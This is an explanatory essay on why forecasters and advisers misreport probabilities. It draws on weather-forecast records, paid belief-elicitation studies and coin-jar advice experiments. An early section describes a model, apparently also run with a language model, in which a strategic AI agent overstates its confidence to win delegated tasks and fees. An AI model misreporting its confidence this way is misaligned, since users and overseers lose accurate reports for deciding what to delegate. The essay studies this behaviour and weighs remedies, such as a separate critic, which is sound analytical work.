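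Guo and Shmaya also checked the "hot" label that the property site Redfin gave to homes it estimated had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 homes labelled hot in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. The test covers one market in one month, and a poor model or a sales motive could explain the gap equally well. Either way, a buyer could treat the label as a 53% chance but couldn't tell from it which of the hot homes would sell quickly.

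### When only reputation restrains the agent

Some forecasters are paid based on the user's decision and receive no score. In *The Confidence Game*, an agent earns a fixed fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if the task fails, so its only reason not to overstate its confidence is its reputation. In each of two rounds, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. The user wants to delegate only the easy tasks, but doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic, and sees the outcome only after delegating.

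Honest reporting breaks down if the user expects it from every agent. The user would then attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a strategic agent would claim high confidence even on a hard task, because failing wouldn't cast doubt on its honesty. In the last round, the agent has no future fees to protect.

How often the agent overstates its confidence in the first round depends on how secure its reputation is. Take a user who delegates only after a high report:

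- If the user's trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent claims high confidence on every hard task.
- If trust would survive a success but not a failure, the agent weighs today's fee against the risk of losing the next one. Suppose hard tasks succeed 20% of the time. A false claim then puts the next fee at risk 80% of the time, so the agent always makes it if today's fee matters to it more than 0.8 times as much as the next.
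- If the user would stop trusting the agent after any delegated task, it always overstates only when today's fee matters more than the next one.

An agent that is too patient to overstate every time still overstates sometimes. If it never did, users would go back to blaming its failures on bad luck, and it could lie safely. When the agent could lose its reputation over a single failure, it generally overstates more often the more the user believes in its honesty and ability, so a good reputation is a poor reason to take its reports at face value.

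Understating is rarer. A rejected agent produces no outcome that could count against it, but it loses the fee. An agent gains from hiding an easy task only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always give high reports on easy tasks, so the user would read low reports this way only if they believed that most agents are strategic. Even then, agents that understate on easy tasks also overstate on some hard ones.

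A user who knows all this can only partly correct the reports. Suppose half of agents are honest, 60% of tasks are easy, and easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 20%. If strategic agents always report high, a high report means a 72.5% chance of success. A user who needs at least a 70% chance will delegate every task with a high report, including some hard ones. A user who needs at least 75% will delegate nothing, so honest agents will lose even their easy tasks.

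The theoretical model is deliberately small. It has two kinds of task and a user who never delegates just to learn about the agent. A language model playing the agent also overstated its confidence, but less than the theory predicts.

### Paying for honesty

If the forecaster's stake is the problem, the user can try to cancel it. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a company that asks a division head to forecast demand for a product before deciding whether to develop it. She wants the project for her division, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The company can pay her

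payment = proper score − her benefit from the decision that follows

The deduction cancels the expert's benefit from the decision, so only the proper score is left. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The expert doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as she can check afterwards which decision the company made.

In the threshold example, the user would charge each approved forecaster 0.04, the value of approval in units of the Brier score. The charge has to be accurate. If the user charges 0.03, a benefit of 0.01 remains, and its square root is 0.1, so everyone who believes the probability is between 70% and 80% still reports 80%. A charge that is a quarter too low therefore only halves the range of beliefs that forecasters exaggerate. If the user charges 0.05, forecasters who believe the probability is between 80% and 90%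 do better to report just under 80% and avoid the charge. Boutilier shows more generally that if the user knows each benefit to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting.

The expert must also agree to take part. She may prefer to say nothing and hope for the decision she wants, so the payment must leave her at least as well off as staying silent would. When her interests directly oppose the user's, the payment can be as large as the difference in value to her between the best and worst decisions for her. Boutilier therefore advises asking experts whose interests match the user's or whose stake is small. A developer training a model doesn't need its consent, but still has to know how much the training rewards approval.

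The user could instead keep the threshold secret or make approval partly random. Both reduce the incentive to misreport without removing it. Randomness makes the chance of approval change gradually with the reported probability, which can turn bunching at the threshold into the kind of exaggeration that a recalibration map can correct. But it also means rejecting some good tasks and approving some bad ones.

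Score-based payments work only if forecasts for rejected tasks are scored too, which is difficult when a rejected task has no outcome. If the user applies the Brier penalty only to approved tasks, a forecaster who is 90% confident expects a penalty of 0.09 if her task is approved. Approval is worth only 0.04 to her, so she understates her confidence to avoid being scored. If the user instead pays 1 minus the Brier score for each approved task, everyone whose confidence is below 80% does better to claim 80%. Checking a random sample of rejected tasks and giving their scores extra weight would reduce both problems.

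### Committing to a rule or separating the roles

A user who raises the threshold to 100% has to keep to it. If a forecaster reports 85%, the user will be tempted to approve, since the real requirement is only 80%. Once forecasters expect that exception, everyone whose actual probability is between 65% and 85% will report 85% to pass.

Lovén and colleagues propose a broader commitment. The user fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone in which situations, and the agent hands everything else, including tasks on which its confidence is too low, to a person or a more capable system. This preserves helpfulness and calibration but takes away some of the agent's autonomy. It requires a competent substitute and a way to enforce honest reports, because an agent with the same payoff would still gain by exaggerating its confidence on a permitted task. If approval depended only on the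 type of task and ignored the stated confidence, the Brier score would reward honesty again, but the user couldn't use that confidence to improve the decision.

Their other proposal is to have one part of the system choose the action and a separate critic, trained only on the accuracy of its forecasts, report the confidence that the user compares with the threshold. A brokerage could do the same by taking forecasts from an analyst who earns no commission. Because the critic doesn't benefit from approval, it has no incentive to exaggerate, and nobody needs to enforce honesty or estimate the value of approval. Tasks that fail the threshold are left undone unless someone else takes them over.

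The critic also needs as much information about the chance of success as the part that acts, and its score is a poor measure of whether it has that information. If its forecasts are five points too high or too low at random, and beliefs are spread evenly, it wrongly passes 2.5% of all tasks, but its average Brier score worsens by only 0.0025. Halving its errors halves the wrong approvals but cuts the increase in Brier score by three-quarters, so a critic with an almost perfect score can still pass a noticeable number of bad tasks. The separation also has to hold during development, because a developer who keeps whichever critic lets the system finish the most tasks rewards exaggeration, even if the critic's training did not.

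## Evidence from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain for decades, and they usually learn within a day or two whether it rained. Some work for public agencies and others for companies that need an audience, so their records can help show when forecasters report probabilities that differ from what they believe. The records contain biases that users could correct, and one broadcaster reportedly introduced such a bias on purpose. The records are less useful for studying motives, because we can't tell what a forecaster believed from a gap between forecasts and outcomes.

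### The National Weather Service

The Travelers Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecasting agency, tried them in Los Angeles and San Francisco soon afterwards and started a nationwide program in 1965. As Winkler and Murphy (1975) explain in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, a forecast of 30% officially means a 30% chance of at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at an average point in the forecast area. (This is the meteorologist Allan Murphy, not the Murphy who tested recalibration maps on ForecastBench.)

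In the winter of 1972–73, Winkler and Murphy had 14 National Weather Service forecasters in St. Louis give both the usual probability of rain at a single point and the probability of rain at at least one of 20 gauges around the city. Over 771 sets of forecasts, the point probabilities were quite reliable (meteorologists' term for calibrated), but the area probabilities were considerably too low on average. The forecasters had years of practice and feedback with point probabilities and probably much less with area probabilities. A correction learned from their point forecasts would have changed little, so their area forecasts would still have been too low.

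Some forecasters may have been estimating a different probability from the official one. In a survey of almost 700 NWS forecasters that Winkler and Murphy cite, 40.1% preferred the official definition, the chance of rain at a given point, and 35.6% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The answers also indicated that forecasters sometimes used unofficial definitions in their work. If each point has a 30% chance of rain and the area as a whole has a 50% chance, a forecaster who has the whole area in mind and says 50% will appear to exaggerate, because the agency checks her forecast against a single gauge. The reported results concern definitions and don't show whether forecasters knowingly stated probabilities they didn't believe.

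A much larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), compared almost 13 million forecasts from the NWS and two companies with the weather at 734 US stations from November 2008 to October 2010. Most of the probabilities the NWS used failed the study's calibration test, but the test is very strict with so many forecasts. For example, if the NWS said 40% on 20,000 occasions, a gap of one percentage point between the forecast and the observed frequency would be enough to fail. The test also treats forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations. The NWS's errors were mostly modest. Adding five percentage points to its next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have improved their calibration. Rounding probably explains some of the error, because a stated 40% seemed to stand for anything from 40% to 50%.

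### The Weather Channel's record

The Weather Channel is a commercial broadcaster that also publishes forecasts online. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim collected its forecasts once a day from November 2, 2004, to January 16, 2006. They began with one city in each state and dropped eight whose weather stations were too far away or at too different an elevation. This left 169,163 forecasts for 42 cities, from the same day to nine days ahead. Each gave the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., to the nearest 10%.

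Same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. The channel forecast a 20% chance on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them, which accounts for about four-fifths of the overestimate. Forecasts of 30% were also too high, while those from 40% to 90% needed no correction. It sometimes rained after a forecast of 0% and sometimes stayed dry after one of 100%. Bickel and Kim suggest avoiding both numbers, since a single exception proves them wrong.

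Part of the same-day gap may come from the measurement method, which counted only rain that fell after the forecast was collected. Next-day forecasts avoid this problem and were still 3.4 points too high on average. Same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high from April to September, compared with 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

Eight and nine days ahead, the channel's forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the average frequency of rain would have had. Eight days ahead, the channel gave a 60% chance of rain in almost a quarter of its forecasts and a 50% chance in only 95 out of 16,815. Nine days ahead, it rained only 12% to 32% of the time, whatever the stated probability. The channel's meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so these probabilities came almost directly from computers. At shorter range, the meteorologists made the forecasts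 much better overall but introduced the bias at the low end.

The University of Texas' *What's the chance of rain?* shows how often it rained after each stated probability in the 2008–2010 record. The next table combines its results for the West with those from the University of Texas table for the Northeast, all for April to September. A dash means there were too few forecasts.

| Stated probability | Rain, next day, West | Rain, next day, Northeast | Rain, eight days ahead, Northeast |
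|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 21% |
| 20% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 30% | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| 40% | 42% | 52% | 31% |
| 50% | 64% | 59% | 33% |
| 60% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| 70% | 84% | 87% | – |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | – |
| 90% | 91% | 91% | – |
| 100% | – | 96% | – |

The low next-day forecasts were still too high, but many of the higher ones were now too low. The frequency of rain also jumped by about 20 percentage points between forecasts of 20% and 30%. A straight line in log odds would smooth over that jump, so a separate correction for each stated probability works better here. Higher forecasts also didn't always mean more frequent rain. Bickel and colleagues found that, across the country, it rained 84% of the time after a next-day forecast of 70%, more often than after one of 80%.

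### Hedging and the wet bias

People call the channel's exaggeration of small chances of rain its "wet bias". It counts as hedging only if the forecasters didn't believe the probabilities they gave. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* uses Murphy and Epstein's 1967 definition, under which a forecaster hedges whenever she states a probability other than the one she believes. This definition covers exaggeration as well as caution, and it includes pre-compensation. A forecaster who says 20% but believes 5% is hedging. If she believes 20%, she is only miscalibrated, but her record looks the same.

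A proper score removes the gain from hedging, but converting it to a skill score can bring that gain back. Weather services often report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always states the average frequency of rain. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if this average is calculated from the same outcomes being scored, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a long record. Where rain is uncommon, the comparison score is harder to beat in periods with few wet days, so errors in those periods lower the skill score more. A forecaster judged on a short record therefore does better to state slightly lower probabilities than she believes. This wouldn't explain a wet bias, and the effect is negligible over thousands of forecasts.

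The usual explanation for the wet bias is commercial. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that The Weather Channel had admitted to deliberately raising low probabilities of rain, for example from 5% to 20%. Viewers who see 5% may assume that it won't rain and get angry when it does. Silver quoted Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, as saying that if the forecast has "zero bias in precipitation, we are in trouble".

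Bickel and Kim, who had also consulted Rose, suggested a different cause. The channel's forecasters didn't set the probability directly. They changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software may have treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent. If the channel still used this software in 2008–2010, the software could also explain the jump in the frequency of rain between 20% and 30%.

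Both explanations could be right. The software may have produced the bias, and a company that feared complaints about unexpected rain would have had little reason to remove it. The admission is good evidence that someone at the channel wanted the bias, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was deliberate. The channel also gave a 0% chance of rain in about a quarter of its same-day forecasts, which is strange if its main worry was surprising people with rain.

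Comparing employers doesn't answer the question either. The next table shows the average next-day forecast and the frequency of rain for all three providers in the 2008–2010 record. CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses, issued forecasts covering 24 hours instead of 12, so it rained more often in its forecast periods.

| Provider | October–March: forecast | October–March: rain | April–September: forecast | April–September: rain |
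|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWS | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| The Weather Channel | 24.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| CustomWeather | 27.6% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |

CustomWeather had the largest bias of the three, toward dry weather. Selling forecasts therefore doesn't always lead to a wet bias, although CustomWeather's business customers may complain about different mistakes than television viewers do. The NWS forecasts also look too dry, but its website usually left out probabilities below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted the missing probabilities as 0%. That lowers the NWS's average forecast even if its forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

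The evidence on local television forecasts is mixed. Silver's book described stations where it rained only about 70% of the time after a forecast of 100%, but *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* cites a 1988 study by Driscoll of a small number of US sites, in which television and NWS rain probabilities were about equally accurate.

A broadcaster that exaggerates small chances of rain loses little accuracy. Saying 20% when the chance is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score of that forecast. Across all of The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, the exaggeration raised the average score by about 0.006, from what would otherwise have been 0.089.

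### Allowing for how the public reads a forecast

The best-documented case of forecasters adjusting to their audience is The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50%. According to Bickel and colleagues, the channel did this intentionally because it believed people would take 50% to mean that it didn't know. A 50% forecast is informative, though, because it is more than twice the average frequency of rain. The channel was anticipating a misreading by viewers rather than a recalibration map, but moving its forecasts of 50% to 60% would still cause bunching at 60%.

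The wet bias would be a similar adjustment if Silver's account is right. Someone who ignores a 5% chance of rain may take a 20% chance seriously. Once viewers learn that the channel's 20% means about 5%, they can start ignoring 20% too, and the channel would then have to forecast 30% to get the same response. The 2008–2010 record shows no such escalation at 20%. Rain followed those forecasts somewhat more often than in the earlier study, although the two records cover different places and lead times.

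It is unclear how much the public discounts forecasts. The meteorology blog Wasatch Weather Weenies (2016) says that false alarms make people less sensitive to later forecasts, but offers no data. Bickel and colleagues assume instead, without surveying users, that most people take the stated probability at face value because few would know how to correct it. Without measurements of how people read forecasts, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster who allows for discounting helps or misleads her audience.

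Public reactions can also give forecasters a reason to be cautious. In April 2009, Britain's Met Office announced that a "barbecue summer" was "odds on", and later explained that it had given a 65% chance of warm, dry weather. Rainfall that summer was 40% above average, and the press criticized the agency heavily. An agency that expects such criticism whenever a 65% forecast fails may prefer to make vaguer forecasts.

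Hurricane forecasters may face a related temptation to move a storm's predicted track only part of the way when new evidence arrives, for fear that large changes will damage their credibility. Successive forecasts could reveal this. If the evidence supports moving the track 100 kilometers west and a forecaster moves it only 50, her next forecast will tend to move it west again, whereas the direction of an honest and well-informed forecaster's next change is unpredictable. A forecaster who is slow to accept new evidence would produce the same pattern, so one would also need to know what she privately believed. None of these rain studies tests whether hurricane forecasters do this.

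### Correcting a weather forecast

Anyone can use the published University of Texas tables to recalibrate a forecast. Someone in the Northeast who brings in the laundry whenever the chance of rain exceeds 15% can read a next-day forecast of 20% in July as 11% and leave the laundry outside. They don't have to know whether the bias came from software, a commercial motive or an honest mistake, as long as it stays the same.

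But the correction has to match the kind of forecast. In the West, from April to September, it rained after 58% of next-day forecasts of 60% but after only 29% of eight-day forecasts of 60%. The table's figure for all lead times combined is 36%. A user who applied it to tomorrow's forecast would replace a nearly correct 60% with a number that is much too low.

Combining forecasts for different places can lead to the same mistake. In *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students*, Decker analyzed 6,688 rain forecasts that students made in a game at Rutgers University in 2010 and 2011. Across both locations, it rained 47% of the time when students forecast a 30% chance, so Decker suggests that students add ten points to forecasts between 20% and 60%. But at the game's home location, it rained only 12% of the time when they forecast 50%, partly because the game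 didn't count traces of rain. Adding ten points there would make a large error worse. The students' forecasts were too low at the other location, which the instructor chose for its difficulty.

Biases also change over time. In Bickel and Kim's study, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts from April to September were 6.4 points too high on average. In the 2008–2010 record, they were 0.6 points too high. A user who kept subtracting 6.4 points would have been almost six points too low on average. Different locations or weather may explain the change, or the channel may have improved its forecasts. The channel still avoided 50%, so any improvement was partial.

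Computer forecasts can change without anyone reacting to a correction. The US government's Weather Prediction Center notes in its *Subjective List of Model Performance Characteristics* that its models get upgrades several times a year. Even a slight change to one component can greatly alter a model's performance, which makes consistent biases hard to identify.

These studies come closest to reporting a reaction when Bickel and colleagues describe telling CustomWeather's founder about odd patterns in its longer-range forecasts. He explained that the company had to derive those probabilities from forecasts of rainfall totals, and said the method needed improvement. Improving the method would not be pre-compensation. Decker planned to show students their own calibration during the game and left open whether their forecasts would improve.

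None of these studies shows a forecaster changing her reports to offset a published correction, but none compared forecasts made with and without knowledge of one, so they don't show that forecasters ignore corrections either. Weather forecasters also had little reason to react, since few people were likely to use the tables and nobody scored or paid the forecasters on the corrected number. The weather record therefore supports correcting a stable bias, separately for each kind of forecast and with regular checks on new data. It is much weaker evidence that correction would work for a forecaster, human or machine, who knows the correction and has a stake in the corrected number.

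## Evidence from experiments on advisers and paid belief reports

Laboratory experiments allow a comparison that the weather records don't. An experimenter can warn some advisers that their listeners will have a reason to discount their advice, leave other advisers unwarned, and compare the advice the two groups give. The closest experiments involve advisers with a conflict of interest, who gain when the listener gets the answer wrong. These advisers can expect a discount but aren't told how large it will be, like a forecaster who knows that a correction is coming but not how strong it is.

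### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. About half of the 147 participants were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The rest were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read. There were six jars, worth $18.16 on average. The experimenter shuffled the advice in every round so that an adviser couldn't build a reputation with any one estimator.

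Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value and less for larger errors, down to nothing for errors above $5. In one condition, advisers earned money on the same scale. In the other two, they had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. One of these two conditions hid the conflict from estimators. In the other, a note in large bold type under the advice told them that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimates were. All advisers could also earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate, which measured what they believed.

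| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and estimate, in either direction | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

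Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest added $3.32 to their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict added $7.10. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00 but estimators' average estimate by only $1.33, so estimators removed about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. The increase in exaggeration is statistically significant, but the increases in discounting and in the final estimates are not, and the fall in estimators' pay narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how advisers react to disclosure than of how much disclosure hurts estimators.

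The averages also understate how much disclosure hurt accuracy. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice brought the average estimate under disclosure to within two cents of the average true value. But individual estimates varied more, and the typical error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden. Estimators also did worse with disclosure when Cain measured their errors against the average private estimates of advisers who had no conflict, instead of the true values.

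The discounting may be weak partly because people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one, had no significant effect on their answers. A recalibration map avoids this problem because it applies the same correction every time, but it doesn't adjust if an adviser starts exaggerating more after the user has fitted it.

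### Offsetting the discount or feeling free to mislead

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. One is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser expects the estimator to discount her advice and raises it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which she feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Only strategic exaggeration is pre-compensation, because it depends on the adviser expecting her advice to be discounted. Moral licensing would lead her to exaggerate more even if she thought the estimator would ignore the warning.

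Strategic exaggeration is also puzzling because, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency*, an unscrupulous adviser who could earn more from greater bias should already have exaggerated as much as possible before disclosure. The coin-jar advisers held back, adding $3.32 when they should have added just over $5 to reach the top payment if they expected estimators to follow their advice exactly.

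After disclosure, advisers also suggested values well below those that would have earned them the most. Estimates were about $6 below the advice on average, so an adviser who thought a jar was worth $17, and knew about this discount, would have had to suggest about $28 to get an estimate $5 above her own. The average suggestion was $24.16. Advisers still more than offset the additional discount, since the final estimates rose.

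Later experiments tested the explanations separately. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected listeners to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. Support for licensing was stronger, as participants judged biased advice less unethical when disclosure came first. But that experiment measured moral judgments rather than advice, so we can't tell from it how much of the extra $4 came from licensing.

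The two explanations have different implications for forecasters. A forecaster who wants the user to end up with her own probability has a reason to offset a correction even if she gains nothing from the user's decision. Licensing matters only if she already has a reason to mislead, so any part of the coin-jar effect that comes from licensing may not apply to a forecaster with no stake in the decision.

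### House prices

Critics could object that the jars were too hard to value, and that estimators who discounted inflated advice often moved away from the truth. A follow-up in Cain's dissertation used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators received a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also saw its tax assessment and the prices of comparable homes. The 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for all four houses, and advisers wrote out any disclosure by hand so that estimators would notice it.

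Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,138 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394, though their private estimates were almost the same, at about $203,000 and $204,000. This time disclosure significantly increased how much estimators discounted the advice. Discounting moved their estimates toward the truth, but not enough to offset the advisers' higher suggestions. With disclosure, the average estimate rose from $221,209 to $229,605, an increase that could be due to chance. Estimators' pay fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, and that fall was probably not due to chance.

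The follow-up included a control in which advisers earned more for accurate estimates. Disclosing this incentive barely changed their advice. They suggested $204,331 without disclosure and $204,640 with it, so writing a disclosure statement doesn't by itself distort advice. But these advisers had no reason to expect their advice to be discounted, so the control doesn't test what honest advisers do when they expect that.

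Disclosure also made suggestions from advisers with a conflict of interest vary more, raising their standard deviation from about $36,000 to $56,000. Subtracting the average exaggeration would have left some suggestions much too high and others too low.

### When disclosure didn't backfire

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first reproduced the effect with a different task. Advisers knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Their advice was on average 29 dots too high when their conflict of interest was hidden and 92 too high when it was disclosed. Advisees reported less trust after disclosure, but their estimates were 100 dots too high, so on average they didn't discount the advice.

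Disclosure reduced exaggeration overall when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. They could choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate or, by accepting the conflict, $10 for one at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option was chosen by 63% of advisers who would not have to disclose it and 33% of those who would. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. Among advisers who accepted the conflict, disclosure no longer increased exaggeration. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel less licensed to exaggerate when they have chosen the conflict themselves, although these advisers may also have differed from those in the first experiment, who had no choice.

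*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) gave advisers a reason to protect their reputations. Each adviser estimated the values of two jars and earned 75 cents whenever a client consulted her, plus 50 cents if the client then picked jar A. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars and could see the average ratings before choosing an adviser. An extra star over the rival made clients about 32 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser.

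When the conflict of interest was hidden, advisers valued the same jar about 11 cents lower as jar A than as jar B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the conflict was disclosed, they valued it 52 cents higher as jar A. Reputation seems to have kept advisers honest until disclosure weakened its effect. But 52 cents is only about 3% of a typical jar's value, and each condition had only 18 advisers. The evidence for bias is also weaker once the analysis allows for repeated estimates by the same adviser, which raises the probability of a gap this large arising by chance from about 1% to about 10%.

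For the same pair of estimates, clients were about ten percentage points more likely to pick jar A when they knew that the adviser would gain from it. They didn't become more suspicious, and they may have wanted to help her. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, 52% of people followed an adviser's recommendation of the worse of two lotteries when they didn't know that she would benefit, compared with 81% when she told them. The people she told trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it.

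In a later experiment on financial advice, disclosure didn't lead to either kind of exaggeration, and it hurt the advisers rather than their clients. The experiment had fewer than 30 advisers in each group, so it may have missed a moderate effect.

Several differences between the experiments could explain these results. The coin-jar advisers couldn't refuse the conflict or lose future business, and their pay rose with the estimate up to a maximum. Advisers who refuse a conflict no longer have a reason to exaggerate, and those with a reputation to protect can lose business if they do. But the tasks, payments and participants also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The experiments do show that the same warning can make advice worse, better or no different, depending on what else the adviser stands to gain or lose.

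### A payment rule that makes honesty best

None of these advisers stated a probability. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested how people report probabilities when they know exactly how their pay depends on the report. They used the binarized scoring rule, which converts the Brier score into a chance of winning a prize:

chance of winning $8 = 1 − Brier score

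With an ordinary cash payment based on the Brier score, a cautious person might report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, to make her pay less variable. Here there is only one prize, so anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning it should report her actual belief, whatever her attitude to risk.

The main task required almost no judgment. The experimenters told participants the probability that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then asked them to report that probability. If the stated probability is 80%, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance whichever urn was selected.

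All participants read that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for any report they considered. A second group saw the same chances and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third saw no numbers about the payment. A fourth started without numbers but learned after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The table shows how often people reported something other than the probability they had been given.

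| Information about payment | All false reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full, with calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

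The last two columns don't add up to the one before them because some reports were on the wrong side of 50%. Full information nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and the errors tended toward the center. Only 15% of participants with full information reported the right probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without it. The false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, so they weren't just entry mistakes.

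Danz and colleagues estimate that, for probabilities other than 50%, 38% of the false reports under full information would have happened anyway. They attribute about 25% to trouble combining the two chances of winning, since the calculator prevented roughly that many. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to hedge. Some participants said afterwards that they chose 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Reporting 70% instead of a true 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, so a slight preference for safety is enough to make the lower report attractive.

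This explanation fits the feedback group less well. Participants in that group made false reports more often as they learned about the payments, but most of the increase was toward the nearer end of the scale. Information about incentives seems to have distorted reports in more than one way.

The errors also caused answers to bunch at 50%. In later questions, participants had to update the probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, 11.6% of answers under full information were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% without the numbers. A recalibration map can't recover the beliefs behind those 50% answers.

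This loss can change a researcher's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition, asking participants how likely it was that they had outperformed others at adding numbers. When participants weren't given the payment details, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original experiment, and this difference helped explain why more men chose to compete. When participants were given the details, the gap in reported confidence disappeared.

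### Attempts to repeat the result

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the center. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely but doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way.

Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a plan to repeat the original experiment with 140 new participants recruited at a conference. They would give probabilities in the UK National Lottery, where the right answers are known, and half would see details of the payment rule. The experiment ran in October 2025, but the registry lists a final sample of eight people and gives no results or data. That sample is far too small to confirm or refute the original finding.

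*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by Healy and Kagel, provides the strongest challenge. Participants answered alone and in teams of two, and the teams discussed their answers by text, so the experimenters could look for plans to misreport. Among people who answered alone with full information about the binarized rule, 97% gave the right probability for a jar with a 60% chance of red, and 85% did so for a coin flip. Without payment details, 92% and 94% did so, which means the information had no consistent effect on these easy questions. The messages contained little evidence of manipulation. Only 8 of 61 teams under the binarized rule ever entered something other than the belief they had stated.

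Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards exaggeration, in which a participant's chance of winning equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. Someone who believes 60% has a 52% chance of winning if she reports 60% and a 60% chance if she reports 100%. Yet about 90% of individuals, and every team, reported 60% for the jar. On another question, a member of one team noticed that reporting 100% would raise their chance of winning, and the team reported it, but this was unusual. Most participants apparently either didn't look for a better report or preferred to tell the truth.

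Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen design explains why their results differ from the earlier ones. Danz and colleagues used a slider, which makes exact answers harder, and displayed the known probability in small type. But their participants who weren't given payment details used the same slider and made half as many false reports, so the slider can't fully explain the difference. The numbers beside it may have distracted people or led them to hedge. Healy and Kagel also changed the participants, instructions and payments, and they don't regard their result as a failed replication.

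Evidence from online experiments also gives little support for complex payment rules. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule with other methods. According to a summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, simple unpaid questions did as well or better, and the binarized rule performed poorly even among people who were good with numbers.

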